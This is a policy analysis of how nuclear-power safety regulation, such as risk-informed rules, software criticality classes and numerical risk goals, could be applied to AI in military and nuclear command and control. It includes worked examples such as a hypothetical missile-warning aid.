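# Applying safety regulation to AI in military command and control

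## What command and control is and how dangerous technologies are regulated

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to understand a situation, make decisions and direct forces. The system for nuclear weapons is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and covers everything from early-warning sensors to the transmission of launch orders. Armed forces already use artificial intelligence in conventional command and control, and the nuclear-armed states are considering how much to use it in NC3. Governments have not agreed on what would make such a system safe enough. Civil regulators have worked for decades on a similar problem in nuclear power, where accidents are rare, severe and hard to predict from experience. It is not yet known how much of their method would work in a military command system.

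The boundary of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is hard to draw. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making, and force direction, which means carrying out the president's decisions. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. AI in those conventional systems can therefore influence a nuclear decision even if no one has installed AI in NC3 itself.

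### From sensor to order

Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible missile launches, and that human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi also describes how AI could check the sensors themselves by identifying readings that suggest a broken instrument. This would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

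Software then combines the satellite's report with others into a fused picture of what is where. The main American tool for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, from drone video to intercepted signals, and its computer-vision software marks potential targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, twice the January figure. The Pentagon is still seeking software for missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation that closed on 24 September 2026, describes software that would combine satellite, radar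 and intelligence data and display the result within five seconds of the data's arrival. It would send alerts, each with a confidence score, to human analysts and, over machine-to-machine links, to automated command workflows.

The next step is assessment, or working out what the picture means. Detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is an attack, which depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack. The standard example is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought five too few for a real attack, knew that the system was new, and did not pass the warning on. Sunlight on clouds had set off the false alarm (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). AI already helps with assessment in conventional operations. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump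 administration has renamed the Department of War, launched a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

Those options belong to the next stage, the proposed action. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents are to recommend courses of action, and Maven already has a tool that proposes a weapon for each target. The head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, twenty people who divided the recommendations among themselves and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each.

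Tools like these are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision but have no authority to carry it out. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports the Pentagon's order to make Maven a permanent programme and Palantir's statement that humans select and approve the targets. AI may be given more authority in future, though. According to a Bloomberg report on NDTV, an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and accepts that future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

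The last step is sending the order, and AI is beginning to help run the networks that carry it. Army Cyber Command uses AI agents to help operate and defend the Army's part of the military network. Its commander said in October 2026 that a human still checks all of the agents' work and that the command will give them more autonomy as they prove reliable (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

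It is less clear how far any of this has reached NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, said in mid-2026 that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon, with some progress in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The head of US Strategic Command has since listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI together among current efforts, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, but this does not establish that the AI is going into NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and infers from contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict nuclear launches. This evidence is indirect, and the secrecy of the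 subject makes the inference hard to confirm or dismiss.

### Why armed forces want it, and what could go wrong

The military case for AI starts with speed. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) points out that missiles leave operators only minutes, and that crews short of expensive interceptors must decide quickly where to use them. Satellites and radars also produce more data than analysts can read in a crisis. One US Army corps reportedly uses Maven and about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war, and the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days against Iran. Those figures do not show how many of the targets were the right ones. For nuclear weapons, the most important argument is that better information could make leaders slower to act. Messmer thinks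 AI in early warning could give them more time to decide and to de-escalate, and a tool that weeded out false alarms would do the same.

Saltini and Pan (2024), who study nuclear risk at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that current AI can present false information with full confidence. Messmer adds that almost no data from real nuclear crises exists to train a model on. Errors are harder to catch because a neural network's reasoning is difficult to reconstruct, and an operator with only minutes to decide may have no grounds for challenging it. Many operators will not try, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, grows stronger under stress and time pressure. An adversary could also attack the system or feed it false signals. AI may speed up a crisis as easily as slow it down if each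 side's machines work faster than people can supervise them and one model's mistake becomes the next one's input. Saltini and Pan concede that much of this is speculative, since outsiders know little about NC3 and the models keep changing.

### How regulators write safety rules

A prescriptive requirement specifies a feature or procedure that a system must have, such as a rip-cord on every parachute. A performance-based requirement sets a measurable result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever device. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) limits performance-based rules to cases where missing the target does not in itself create an immediate danger. A skydiver whose parachute opens at 4,800 feet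 can still land safely, but military warning systems may not have a similar margin when they miss a target.

Risk-informed regulation combines engineering rules and judgement with estimates of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For instance, a reactor inspector might spend the most time on the pumps whose failure adds most to the estimated chance of core damage. The NRC distinguishes this approach from "risk-based" regulation, which bases decisions on the numerical estimates alone and which the NRC does not endorse.

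Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. A nuclear reactor, for example, keeps its radioactive material behind metal fuel cladding, a steel vessel and a containment building. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The operator of an oil platform in British waters must submit a safety case, and the regulator must accept it before the platform starts work.

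### How nuclear power moved from fixed rules to estimates of risk

American reactor regulation was prescriptive at first. Regulators chose a set of accidents that a design had to withstand and required redundant safety systems against them, relying on experience, tests and expert judgement. They did not calculate how likely any particular sequence of failures was. In his edits to the NRC white paper, Commissioner McGaffigan credited this approach with caution, the habit of asking "what if we are wrong", but wrote that it could not show how much each component or operator action mattered to the overall risk.

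The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to fill that gap. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of failures leading to an accident and estimates how likely each is. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, investigators recommended wider use of the method, and the NRC expanded its research. A 1995 policy statement committed the agency to using probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters as far as methods and data allowed. The NRC kept its older rules in force while it developed new ones, and it expected some operators to refuse the change.

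The risk estimates did not replace defence in depth, the layers of protection. McGaffigan said the main weakness of probabilistic risk assessment is incompleteness, because analysts cannot identify every threat and cannot model some of the identified ones well. When that uncertainty is too large for a decision, the regulator falls back on defence in depth. AI failures are less familiar than those of pumps and valves, so a regulator of AI would probably have to rely on defence in depth more.

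### A proposal to carry the method across

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three weeks later, Saltini and Pan argued that such a promise does not put a limit on the chance of an accident. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system's output takes effect. This establishes who decides, but not how often that person will face a false warning, how convincing it will look, or how much time there will be to doubt it.

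Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state would then use probabilistic risk assessment to check its own combination of AI and other systems against the limit, tracing how an error such as invented threat data might get past every safeguard. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards. It could otherwise choose its own technology, which matters because nuclear forces differ and AI changes faster than treaties. Saltini and Pan would keep defence in depth because the estimates don't capture human and organisational failure well. They want the United States and China to begin.

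Saltini and Pan's criticism of a bare promise of human control is hard to fault. Petrov was a human in the loop, and he stopped a false alarm. Human operators were also in the loop in 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft. Either result is possible with a person in the loop, so a person's presence is not enough to estimate how often the bad one will occur. The proposal for a numerical limit on risk is less convincing. Such a limit constrains a system only if someone can estimate the system's risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find this infeasible, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little the promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason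 to adopt the limit as a rule.

### Where a command system differs from a reactor

A nuclear reactor's pumps normally fail through wear or bad maintenance, so records of past failures help predict future ones. In military command and control, an adversary looks for weaknesses that the records do not contain and can choose to exploit them during a crisis. Shanahan expects rivals to manipulate warning indicators and fabricate statements by political leaders, so failure rates from peacetime testing may be of little use in predicting failures during a crisis.

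Secrecy makes outside review harder. The NRC published its commissioners' votes and competing edits on the white paper, but the Pentagon has not released its revised targeting doctrine, although the document is unclassified. The Department of War (2026) also issued its AI strategy with a classified annex.

A command system must also work during a war. If operators doubt that a reactor is safe, they can shut it down and investigate. But US doctrine requires nuclear command and control to be assured, timely and survivable throughout a crisis, so switching it off is not a safe option. For example, a hypothetical warning aid might combine satellite and radar data and label each event as attack or no attack. Its designers could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it reports an attack, but it would then miss more real attacks or report them later.

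Finally, the software keeps changing. In its strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War ordered that the newest commercial AI models reach its users within 30 days of public release. It also declared that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave as its users intend. The Defense Innovation Unit lists automated retraining as a feature that would favour a bidder for its missile-threat software. An assessment of the warning aid could therefore be out of date within a month, whereas a reactor's risk assessment describes a plant that its operator alters slowly and on the record.

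## Deciding which AI functions to regulate and how strictly

A regulator should classify functions, meaning the particular jobs that software does in particular systems, rather than approve AI models. The same language model can draft a supply report in one office and summarise a missile warning in another. An invented detail in the supply report may waste someone's afternoon, while one in the warning summary could reach a commander who has minutes to act. A regulator that approved models one at a time would also struggle to keep up with monthly releases.

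Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, argues that the risk of AI in nuclear command depends on at least three factors: the model's properties and limits, where a state uses it, and the human control and backup around it. The last two are matters of integration rather than technology, and they can determine whether the same model is risky or beneficial. In Saltini's example, an opaque image-recognition model with no verification or backup would be very risky in early warning. It could be beneficial there if engineers had largely dealt with its hallucinations and cyber weaknesses and other systems did the same job alongside it.

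### From a list of functions to a class

The invented warning aid shows how classification could work. It is a neural network that labels events as attack or no attack and gives each label a confidence score. A duty officer at a warning centre reads the label and decides whether to report an attack to commanders. The aid cannot send the report itself. The officer can also see the radar tracks on an older display that does not rely on the aid. Suppose the officer must report within five minutes of the label and needs two minutes to check it against the older display.

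Classification starts with a list of functions, which is easiest to draw up by working backwards from decisions. Nuclear doctrines name some of these decisions. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that Russia's 2024 doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches, judging how serious a conventional threat is, and assessing damage to critical state or military infrastructure. AI could contribute to all of these. An inventory of equipment labelled "NC3" would be a worse starting point because the term's meaning varies between countries. In China it has a narrower meaning than in the United States, referring mainly to software for technical command systems.

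The assessors then trace where each output goes. The aid's label goes to the duty officer, but a copy might also go to a headquarters display, where another program uses it to rank threats. The US Army's aviation and missile safety office does this kind of tracing with system-theoretic process analysis, according to *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024). Analysts map who or what controls each part of an operation, then ask what would happen if a control action were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. This identifies accidents that can happen without any component failing, such as when an accurate warning arrives after the deadline. When the office tried the method on a planned family of Army aircraft, it found interfaces that the designers had left out. Mutuel does not consider the method a complete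 solution for AI.

The next step is to identify the worst credible consequence of a wrong output. "Credible" needs a limit, because one can imagine a chain of events in which even a late delivery of spare parts leads to nuclear war. A workable rule is to assume that everyone who receives the wrong output believes it, but that no further unrelated failures occur. Under this rule, the worst credible consequence for the warning aid is that a false report of attack reaches national leaders, or that a real attack goes unreported.

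The assessors also have to rate how far the output determines the decision. The range runs from a report that nobody has to read to a command that takes effect unless someone stops it.

The remaining rating, the time left for correction, is the time before the decision takes effect minus the time someone needs to notice and fix an error. In the illustrative figures, the warning aid leaves three minutes. A negative result would mean that the person checking the decision could not correct an error in time.

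Together the ratings give a class, and the class fixes how much analysis, testing and review the function must pass.

### How the American standard classifies software

US military programmes already do something close to this. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) normally rates a hazard by its severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because nobody can work out the failure probability of a single software function from historical data. Combining severity and control gives an index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the strictest.

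| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured chance to detect a fault and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
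| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, index 3 also drops the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

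The severity scale doesn't go high enough for command and control. A hazard counts as catastrophic if it could cause one death or a loss of $10 million, so an error that could kill a mechanic gets the same rating as one that could start a nuclear war. The standard lets a military service approve its own version of the tables, which gives a regulator a lawful way to add a higher level.

The revision of MIL-STD-882E in force is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). In *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon safety officials, reported that Change 1 added measures on civilian harm and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They expected a new edition, 882F, if senior officials approved one. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, the US defence industry association, noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The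 Army safety office thinks that current requirements probably do not suit AI. It is updating parts of its own software safety regulation, including, according to Mutuel, the criteria for control authority.

The Canadian, British and US civil nuclear regulators issued a joint paper on AI in 2024. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) compare their own method with the principles in that paper, which they associate with modularity, risk management, secure design and continuous oversight, in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They test the method on an imaginary robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one radiation threshold, stops and waits for retrieval above a higher one, and ignores its operator in both states. This gives it a great deal of authority, but that authority does little harm because a stationary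 robot is fairly safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues also vary the effort within a single safety case. Software can update the evidence for low-impact claims, while people handle high-stakes ones. A military regulator could likewise spend its reviewers' time on the few claims that matter most.

### Why tools that only advise score too low

The control categories mostly rate how much authority a function has, and comparing the warning aid with three other invented functions shows the effect. A logistics planner drafts delivery schedules for spare parts for staff to review. Its worst credible error leaves aircraft idle and wastes a few million dollars (an illustrative figure), which counts as critical severity. Combined with control category 4, that gives it index 4, which seems about right.

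A message router chooses the path and priority of messages on a military network, and nobody reviews its choices. It can't be placed in category 5, because the standard reserves that category for software that carries no safety-significant data. The router belongs in category 2 if an independent alarm and a backup channel can catch a fault in time, and in category 1 otherwise. If a lost message could lead to deaths, both categories result in index 1.

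A target-nomination tool proposes targets in a conventional campaign, and an officer decides whether to approve each one. A wrong nomination kills people only if the officer approves it, so the officer does not have to act to avoid an accident. This matches the wording of category 4, which combined with catastrophic severity gives index 3. The category does not account for how long the officer has to decide, which may be little more than a minute per target, as in the Maven calculation.

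The warning aid's false alarms also fit category 4, because no one is harmed if the officer ignores a false attack label. The programme could therefore skip analysing the aid's design and code. An assessor might argue for category 3, which covers safety-critical information used in critical decisions, but that category assumes several independent safeguards, and the aid has only one officer and one older display. Missed attacks are classified differently. If an enemy attack counts as an accident, which is a doubtful reading, category 2 and index 1 apply, because the officer must act at once on what the aid displays. The standard would then be more lenient on false alarms, which could start a nuclear war, than on missed attacks, which leave a country unwarned. An assessor who applied index 1 to the whole aid would reach a sensible result for the wrong reason, and the target-nomination tool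 would stay at index 3.

A finer scale of autonomy would still give the warning aid a low score, so it does not solve this problem. The Army safety office uses six levels for AI, from augmenting a person's abilities to making decisions that nobody can override, and it puts help with human decision-making on the second-lowest level.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) would require closer oversight of any military system that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human oversees it, and that depends on machine-learning methods with risks of their own, such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings. This test covers the target-nomination tool and arguably the warning aid. But because it is a yes-or-no test, it cannot rank the systems it covers. It also excludes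 older software, probably including the partly automated Soviet system behind the 1983 false alarm.

### What the proposals for nuclear command add

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* ranks uses of AI by what is at stake. It treats modelling ageing warheads as lower risk, though a poorly secured model could leak weapon secrets. It ranks early warning and decision support much higher, because people using them must make grave judgements in little time. This approach improves on the control categories because it would not treat the warning aid more leniently for lacking authority.

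The memo calls for a framework but does not set classes itself. It asks five US defence and nuclear bodies to write the framework together, and the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command to apply it. They would test how often a model makes things up under realistic conditions, how operators use it when they are tired or distracted, and how well the model and its operators withstand simulated attacks.

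The memo also puts the number of NC3 components at over 200. Two hundred components can form 19,900 pairs, and although most pairs are not connected, someone has to establish which are. Systems outside NC3 that feed into it add to this work. A regulator could not study every function in depth, so it would need a quick first screening to set aside the logistics planners and leave time for the warning aids. The screening would have to be repeatable because a function's class can change when a new user starts to rely on its output. MIL-STD-882E already advises programmes to reassess old software functions when they join a larger system of systems.

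### Rating influence

The control categories do not rate influence, or how much an output changes what people decide. The simplest way to rate it is to examine the design. Before anyone builds the system, assessors can ask whether the officer has another source of information, whether that source bypasses the AI, and whether there is time to use it. However, an officer who has a second display may never look at it, so officers can depend heavily on the tool even when the design is good.

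An experiment gives better evidence of an AI aid's influence. Experimenters could show officers in a simulator the same ambiguous sensor data many times, switching the aid's label between "attack" and "no attack". The aid's influence is the percentage of "attack" runs in which officers report an attack, minus the percentage of "no attack" runs in which they do. If these were, hypothetically, 62 and 8 per cent, the influence would be 54 percentage points. An aid that everyone ignored would score 0, and one that everyone obeyed would score 100, the same as an aid with full authority. A high score shows that officers' reports depend heavily on the aid being right, but it is not a criticism of the aid, since officers should follow accurate advice.

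The experiment also has weaknesses. Officers in an exercise know that no missiles are coming, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis. The result is available only after the force has paid for a prototype. The simple version of the experiment also misses the effect of information that a tool withholds. If a tool removes suspected false tracks before the officer sees them, the officer cannot disagree with the removal, so the experimenters would have to compare decisions made with and without the hidden tracks.

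A third option is to count how many later functions use the output without going back to the original data. Shanahan worries about small errors that grow as they pass through several connected models, and this count would show where that could happen. But the count is a poor guide to the importance of any single decision, because the warning aid may have only one reader, whose decision may be the one that matters most.

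The design questions seem the best basis for a first classification, supplemented by the count of later users. A regulator should presume that influence is high whenever the person deciding has no separate source or no time to consult it, and let the developer use experimental results to argue for a lower rating. The control rating would then be the higher of the authority and influence ratings. In MIL-STD-882E's terms, a highly influential tool would move up to category 2. A new class above index 1 would cover functions whose errors could contribute to nuclear use, and it might add a review by people outside the programme. The influence ratings below are illustrative and based on the assumption that officers rely heavily on the target-nomination tool and the warning aid.

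| Function | Worst credible consequence | Index as written | Influence | Time for correction | Adapted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner | Idle aircraft, wasted money | 4 | Low | Days | 4 |
| Target-nomination tool | Strike on the wrong people | 3 | High | About a minute | 1 |
| Message router | Urgent message lost or late | 1 | High, as nobody reviews it | Seconds | 1 |
| Warning aid | False report of nuclear attack | 3, or 1 if missed attacks count | High | Three minutes | Above 1 |

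If the tracing showed that the router also carried the warning centre's reports, it would join the warning aid in the class above 1.

### Functions to exclude altogether

Some functions may warrant a ban no matter how much they are tested. The clearest candidate is AI that could authorise or carry out a nuclear launch by itself, which Shanahan considers relatively easy to prohibit. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 already declares that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

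There is a serious case for a stricter proposal, which would keep AI out of the whole launch pipeline, from warning to order, even under human oversight. Oversight can decay until the person who was supposed to decide merely watches, which the Federation's memo counts among the main dangers. Data from real nuclear crises is also so scarce that developers can't produce the evidence that would matter most, however long a regulator waits. Saltini argues that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. A strict reading of that principle rules out any function whose error would be disastrous if people believed it, including the warning aid, while a loose reading allows almost any function with a person nearby. Saltini wants researchers to turn the principle into thresholds for high-risk uses, and until they do, a state that takes it seriously has a reason to choose the strict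 reading. Shanahan does not go that far. He invokes the precautionary principle and accepts that some uses may prove so harmful that they must be prohibited, but he does not want to halt adoption.

A ban is hard to define. A ban on large language models would not cover whatever replaces them. Banning "AI" could include the rule-based software that, as Saltini notes, has been part of nuclear command since the Cold War. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have had the same problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics think the US definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, while another influential definition requires a machine to develop beyond human expectations without human help and so excludes nearly everything in service. A ban on AI in warning systems would also rule out any AI tool that could reduce false alarms, and it might push AI into neighbouring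 intelligence systems, where leaders may not know that it is influencing the information they receive. For that reason, Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options.

These objections to banning a technology are good, but they apply much less to banning a function. A rule that no software may start or complete a launch order without a separate human act will not become outdated when the software changes. Such a rule is harder to write for functions that inform a launch decision. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but Su and colleagues find that states have still not specified which actions those are.

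For warning functions, a conditional exclusion looks better than a permanent one. A regulator could forbid any function whose error might contribute to nuclear use unless the person deciding can check the output, in the time available, against a source that bypasses the AI. On the illustrative figures, the warning aid passes because the officer has five minutes and checking takes two. If the force later retired the older display used for this check, it would have to stop using the aid too, even though the aid's code had not changed.

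## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

A function's class determines how closely a regulator examines it. An authority must still set a safety goal, which is the level of risk the system must stay below. Engineers can advise on whether a goal is measurable and achievable, but choosing one also means judging what risks people should have to bear, and engineers have no special standing to make that judgement.

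### How civil regulators chose their numbers

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, based his proposed limits for nuclear power on risks that people already live with. His upper bound was 1 death a year per 10,000 people, which he took to be the everyday risk that people normally accept. His lower figure, a target for designers, was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Khlaaf and West (2025) quote both figures in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The quotation equates the lower one with 0.1 deaths per million people, but 1 in 100 million is 0.01 per million.

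American reactor regulators took longer to reach their numbers. In 1974 Congress charged the NRC with providing reasonable assurance that the public was adequately protected from the risks of civil nuclear power, which left the commissioners to work out what level of risk was acceptable. They began after a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident made recommendations on the subject. In an early draft, the NRC called its views on acceptable risk, and on trading safety against cost, preliminary. It published a proposed policy in February 1982 and the final one in August 1986. Travers (2001) notes in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy was discussed in many forums before the commissioners issued it. The policy was never a regulation, but it influenced later regulatory decisions.

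Under the policy, the risk of cancer death from reactor operations should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Such a comparison makes a small number easier to defend, but it also determines which harms count. A limit based on each neighbour's cancer risk doesn't cap the total deaths from one accident, so it allows more deaths where more people live near the plant. It also does not count the loss of homes, although the Fukushima accident initially forced about 134,000 people to evacuate.

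The best-known figure in the 1986 policy is a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one large release every 10,000 years. But the commissioners had only proposed the figure for further study. According to the NRC (1998), its staff concluded in 1993 that they could not develop the figure as intended, because any workable definition of a large release made the limit stricter than the goals it was supposed to serve. The agency turned to measures that plants could calculate more easily, such as how often a large release would occur early in an accident. Defining "accidental launch" would take at least as much work.

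### Targets for a single safeguard

Industry uses safety integrity levels to turn a safety goal for a whole plant into limits on how often each safety function, such as an alarm, may fail. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, reaches level 1 if it fails fewer than 1 in 10 times it is needed. The limit is 1 in 100 for level 2, 1 in 1,000 for level 3 and 1 in 10,000 for level 4. These limits apply to random hardware failures. For software, a higher level means stricter development methods. A developer who claimed level 3 for a neural network would therefore be describing how it was built, which is weak evidence of how often it is wrong.

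British nuclear weapons inspectors use a similar threshold. Under the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), a safeguard counts as a full line of defence if it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and a warhead should have at least three independent lines of defence against an unintended nuclear explosion. When there are too few tests to give useful statistics, inspectors may consider qualitative evidence and engineering judgement.

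### What the nuclear weapon criteria cover

The US military also began by guessing what the public would accept. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Pentagon study that assumed people would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were using figures that nobody could compare, because they differed in whether they covered one weapon or the whole stockpile, whether they covered a year or a lifetime, and whether they included the chance of an accident or assumed one had already happened. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled on one set of definitions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) still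 contains essentially the same limits.

| Situation | Event | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions, before launch | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
| Conventional explosive goes off at one point | Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million |
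| After launch, before the final arming signal | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 10,000 |

Britain's target for the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion is 1 in 100 million a year, covering all warheads in a given phase of their life, such as storage or transport. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator treats the target as a guide and sets no lower figure, because nobody could convincingly show that the chance was smaller.

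The American limits on premature detonation cover component malfunctions in a warhead that has received no signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. If the hypothetical warning aid raised a false alarm and a president ordered a launch because of it, the crew would send valid signals and the warheads would explode as designed, so every warhead would still have met its criteria.

Other rules cover the launch equipment. The Department of Defense requires measures to prevent inadvertent launching, and the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) includes numerical limits on the inadvertent activation of "nuclear critical functions". A 1996 Department of Defense manual, since replaced, described inadvertent launch as accidental or unintentional. If a president believed a false warning and ordered a launch, that launch would be intentional,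 so the weapon criteria set no comparable numerical limit for mistaken decisions in command and control.

### A number for accidental launch

Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year, which would fill that gap. Their analysis covers strike recommendations based on false data, so they evidently mean to include mistaken decisions. An agreed definition would have to include these explicitly.

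A yearly limit for one state permits a larger total risk across all states and years. If nine nuclear-armed states all operate exactly at the limit for 50 years, that makes 450 state-years. At a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in that time is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^450, or about 1 in 22,000. At a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the chance is about 1 in 2,200.

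Starr's bounds give a rough idea of whether this is a lot. If, for illustration, any accidental launch led to a war that killed one billion of the world's eight billion people, the nine states together would expose an average person to a risk of death of about 1 in 9 million a year at Saltini and Pan's limit. That is far below Starr's upper bound but about eleven times his target for designers. At the looser limit, the risk would be about 1 in 900,000, close to his figure for natural hazards. This average doesn't show that all the deaths would come at once. Starr distinguished individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A nuclear war could destroy the institutions that survivors depend on, so a goal for accidental launch should probably be stricter than one derived from individual risk alone.

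Saltini and Pan also suggest a broader commitment that AI in nuclear command and control should not increase the risk of nuclear use. This can conflict with the numerical limit. If a state's current risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, an AI tool that halves it meets the commitment but leaves the state above the limit. A state whose current risk is 1 in a billion a year could add a dangerous tool and stay within the limit. There is no agreed estimate of the risk without AI, so it would be sensible to require both.

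Another change could be to set a limit for each crisis, much as Walske's criteria set one limit for normal conditions and another for each accident. A yearly average for the risk of accidental launch hides the difference between a quiet year and a crisis. If a state had one week-long crisis every ten years and all its risk fell in that week, a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year would permit a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 during the crisis. A state with a crisis every year would have to keep the risk in each one ten times lower. A limit per crisis would hold both states to the same standard, though they would need to agree on when a crisis begins.

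### Who should choose it

Khlaaf and West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue that the public should set the limits of acceptable risk through democratic institutions. They draw on Starr, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. How much risk to accept depends on public values, so elected representatives and regulators should decide it. Governments have not set such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some "AI safety" organisations have set their own instead.

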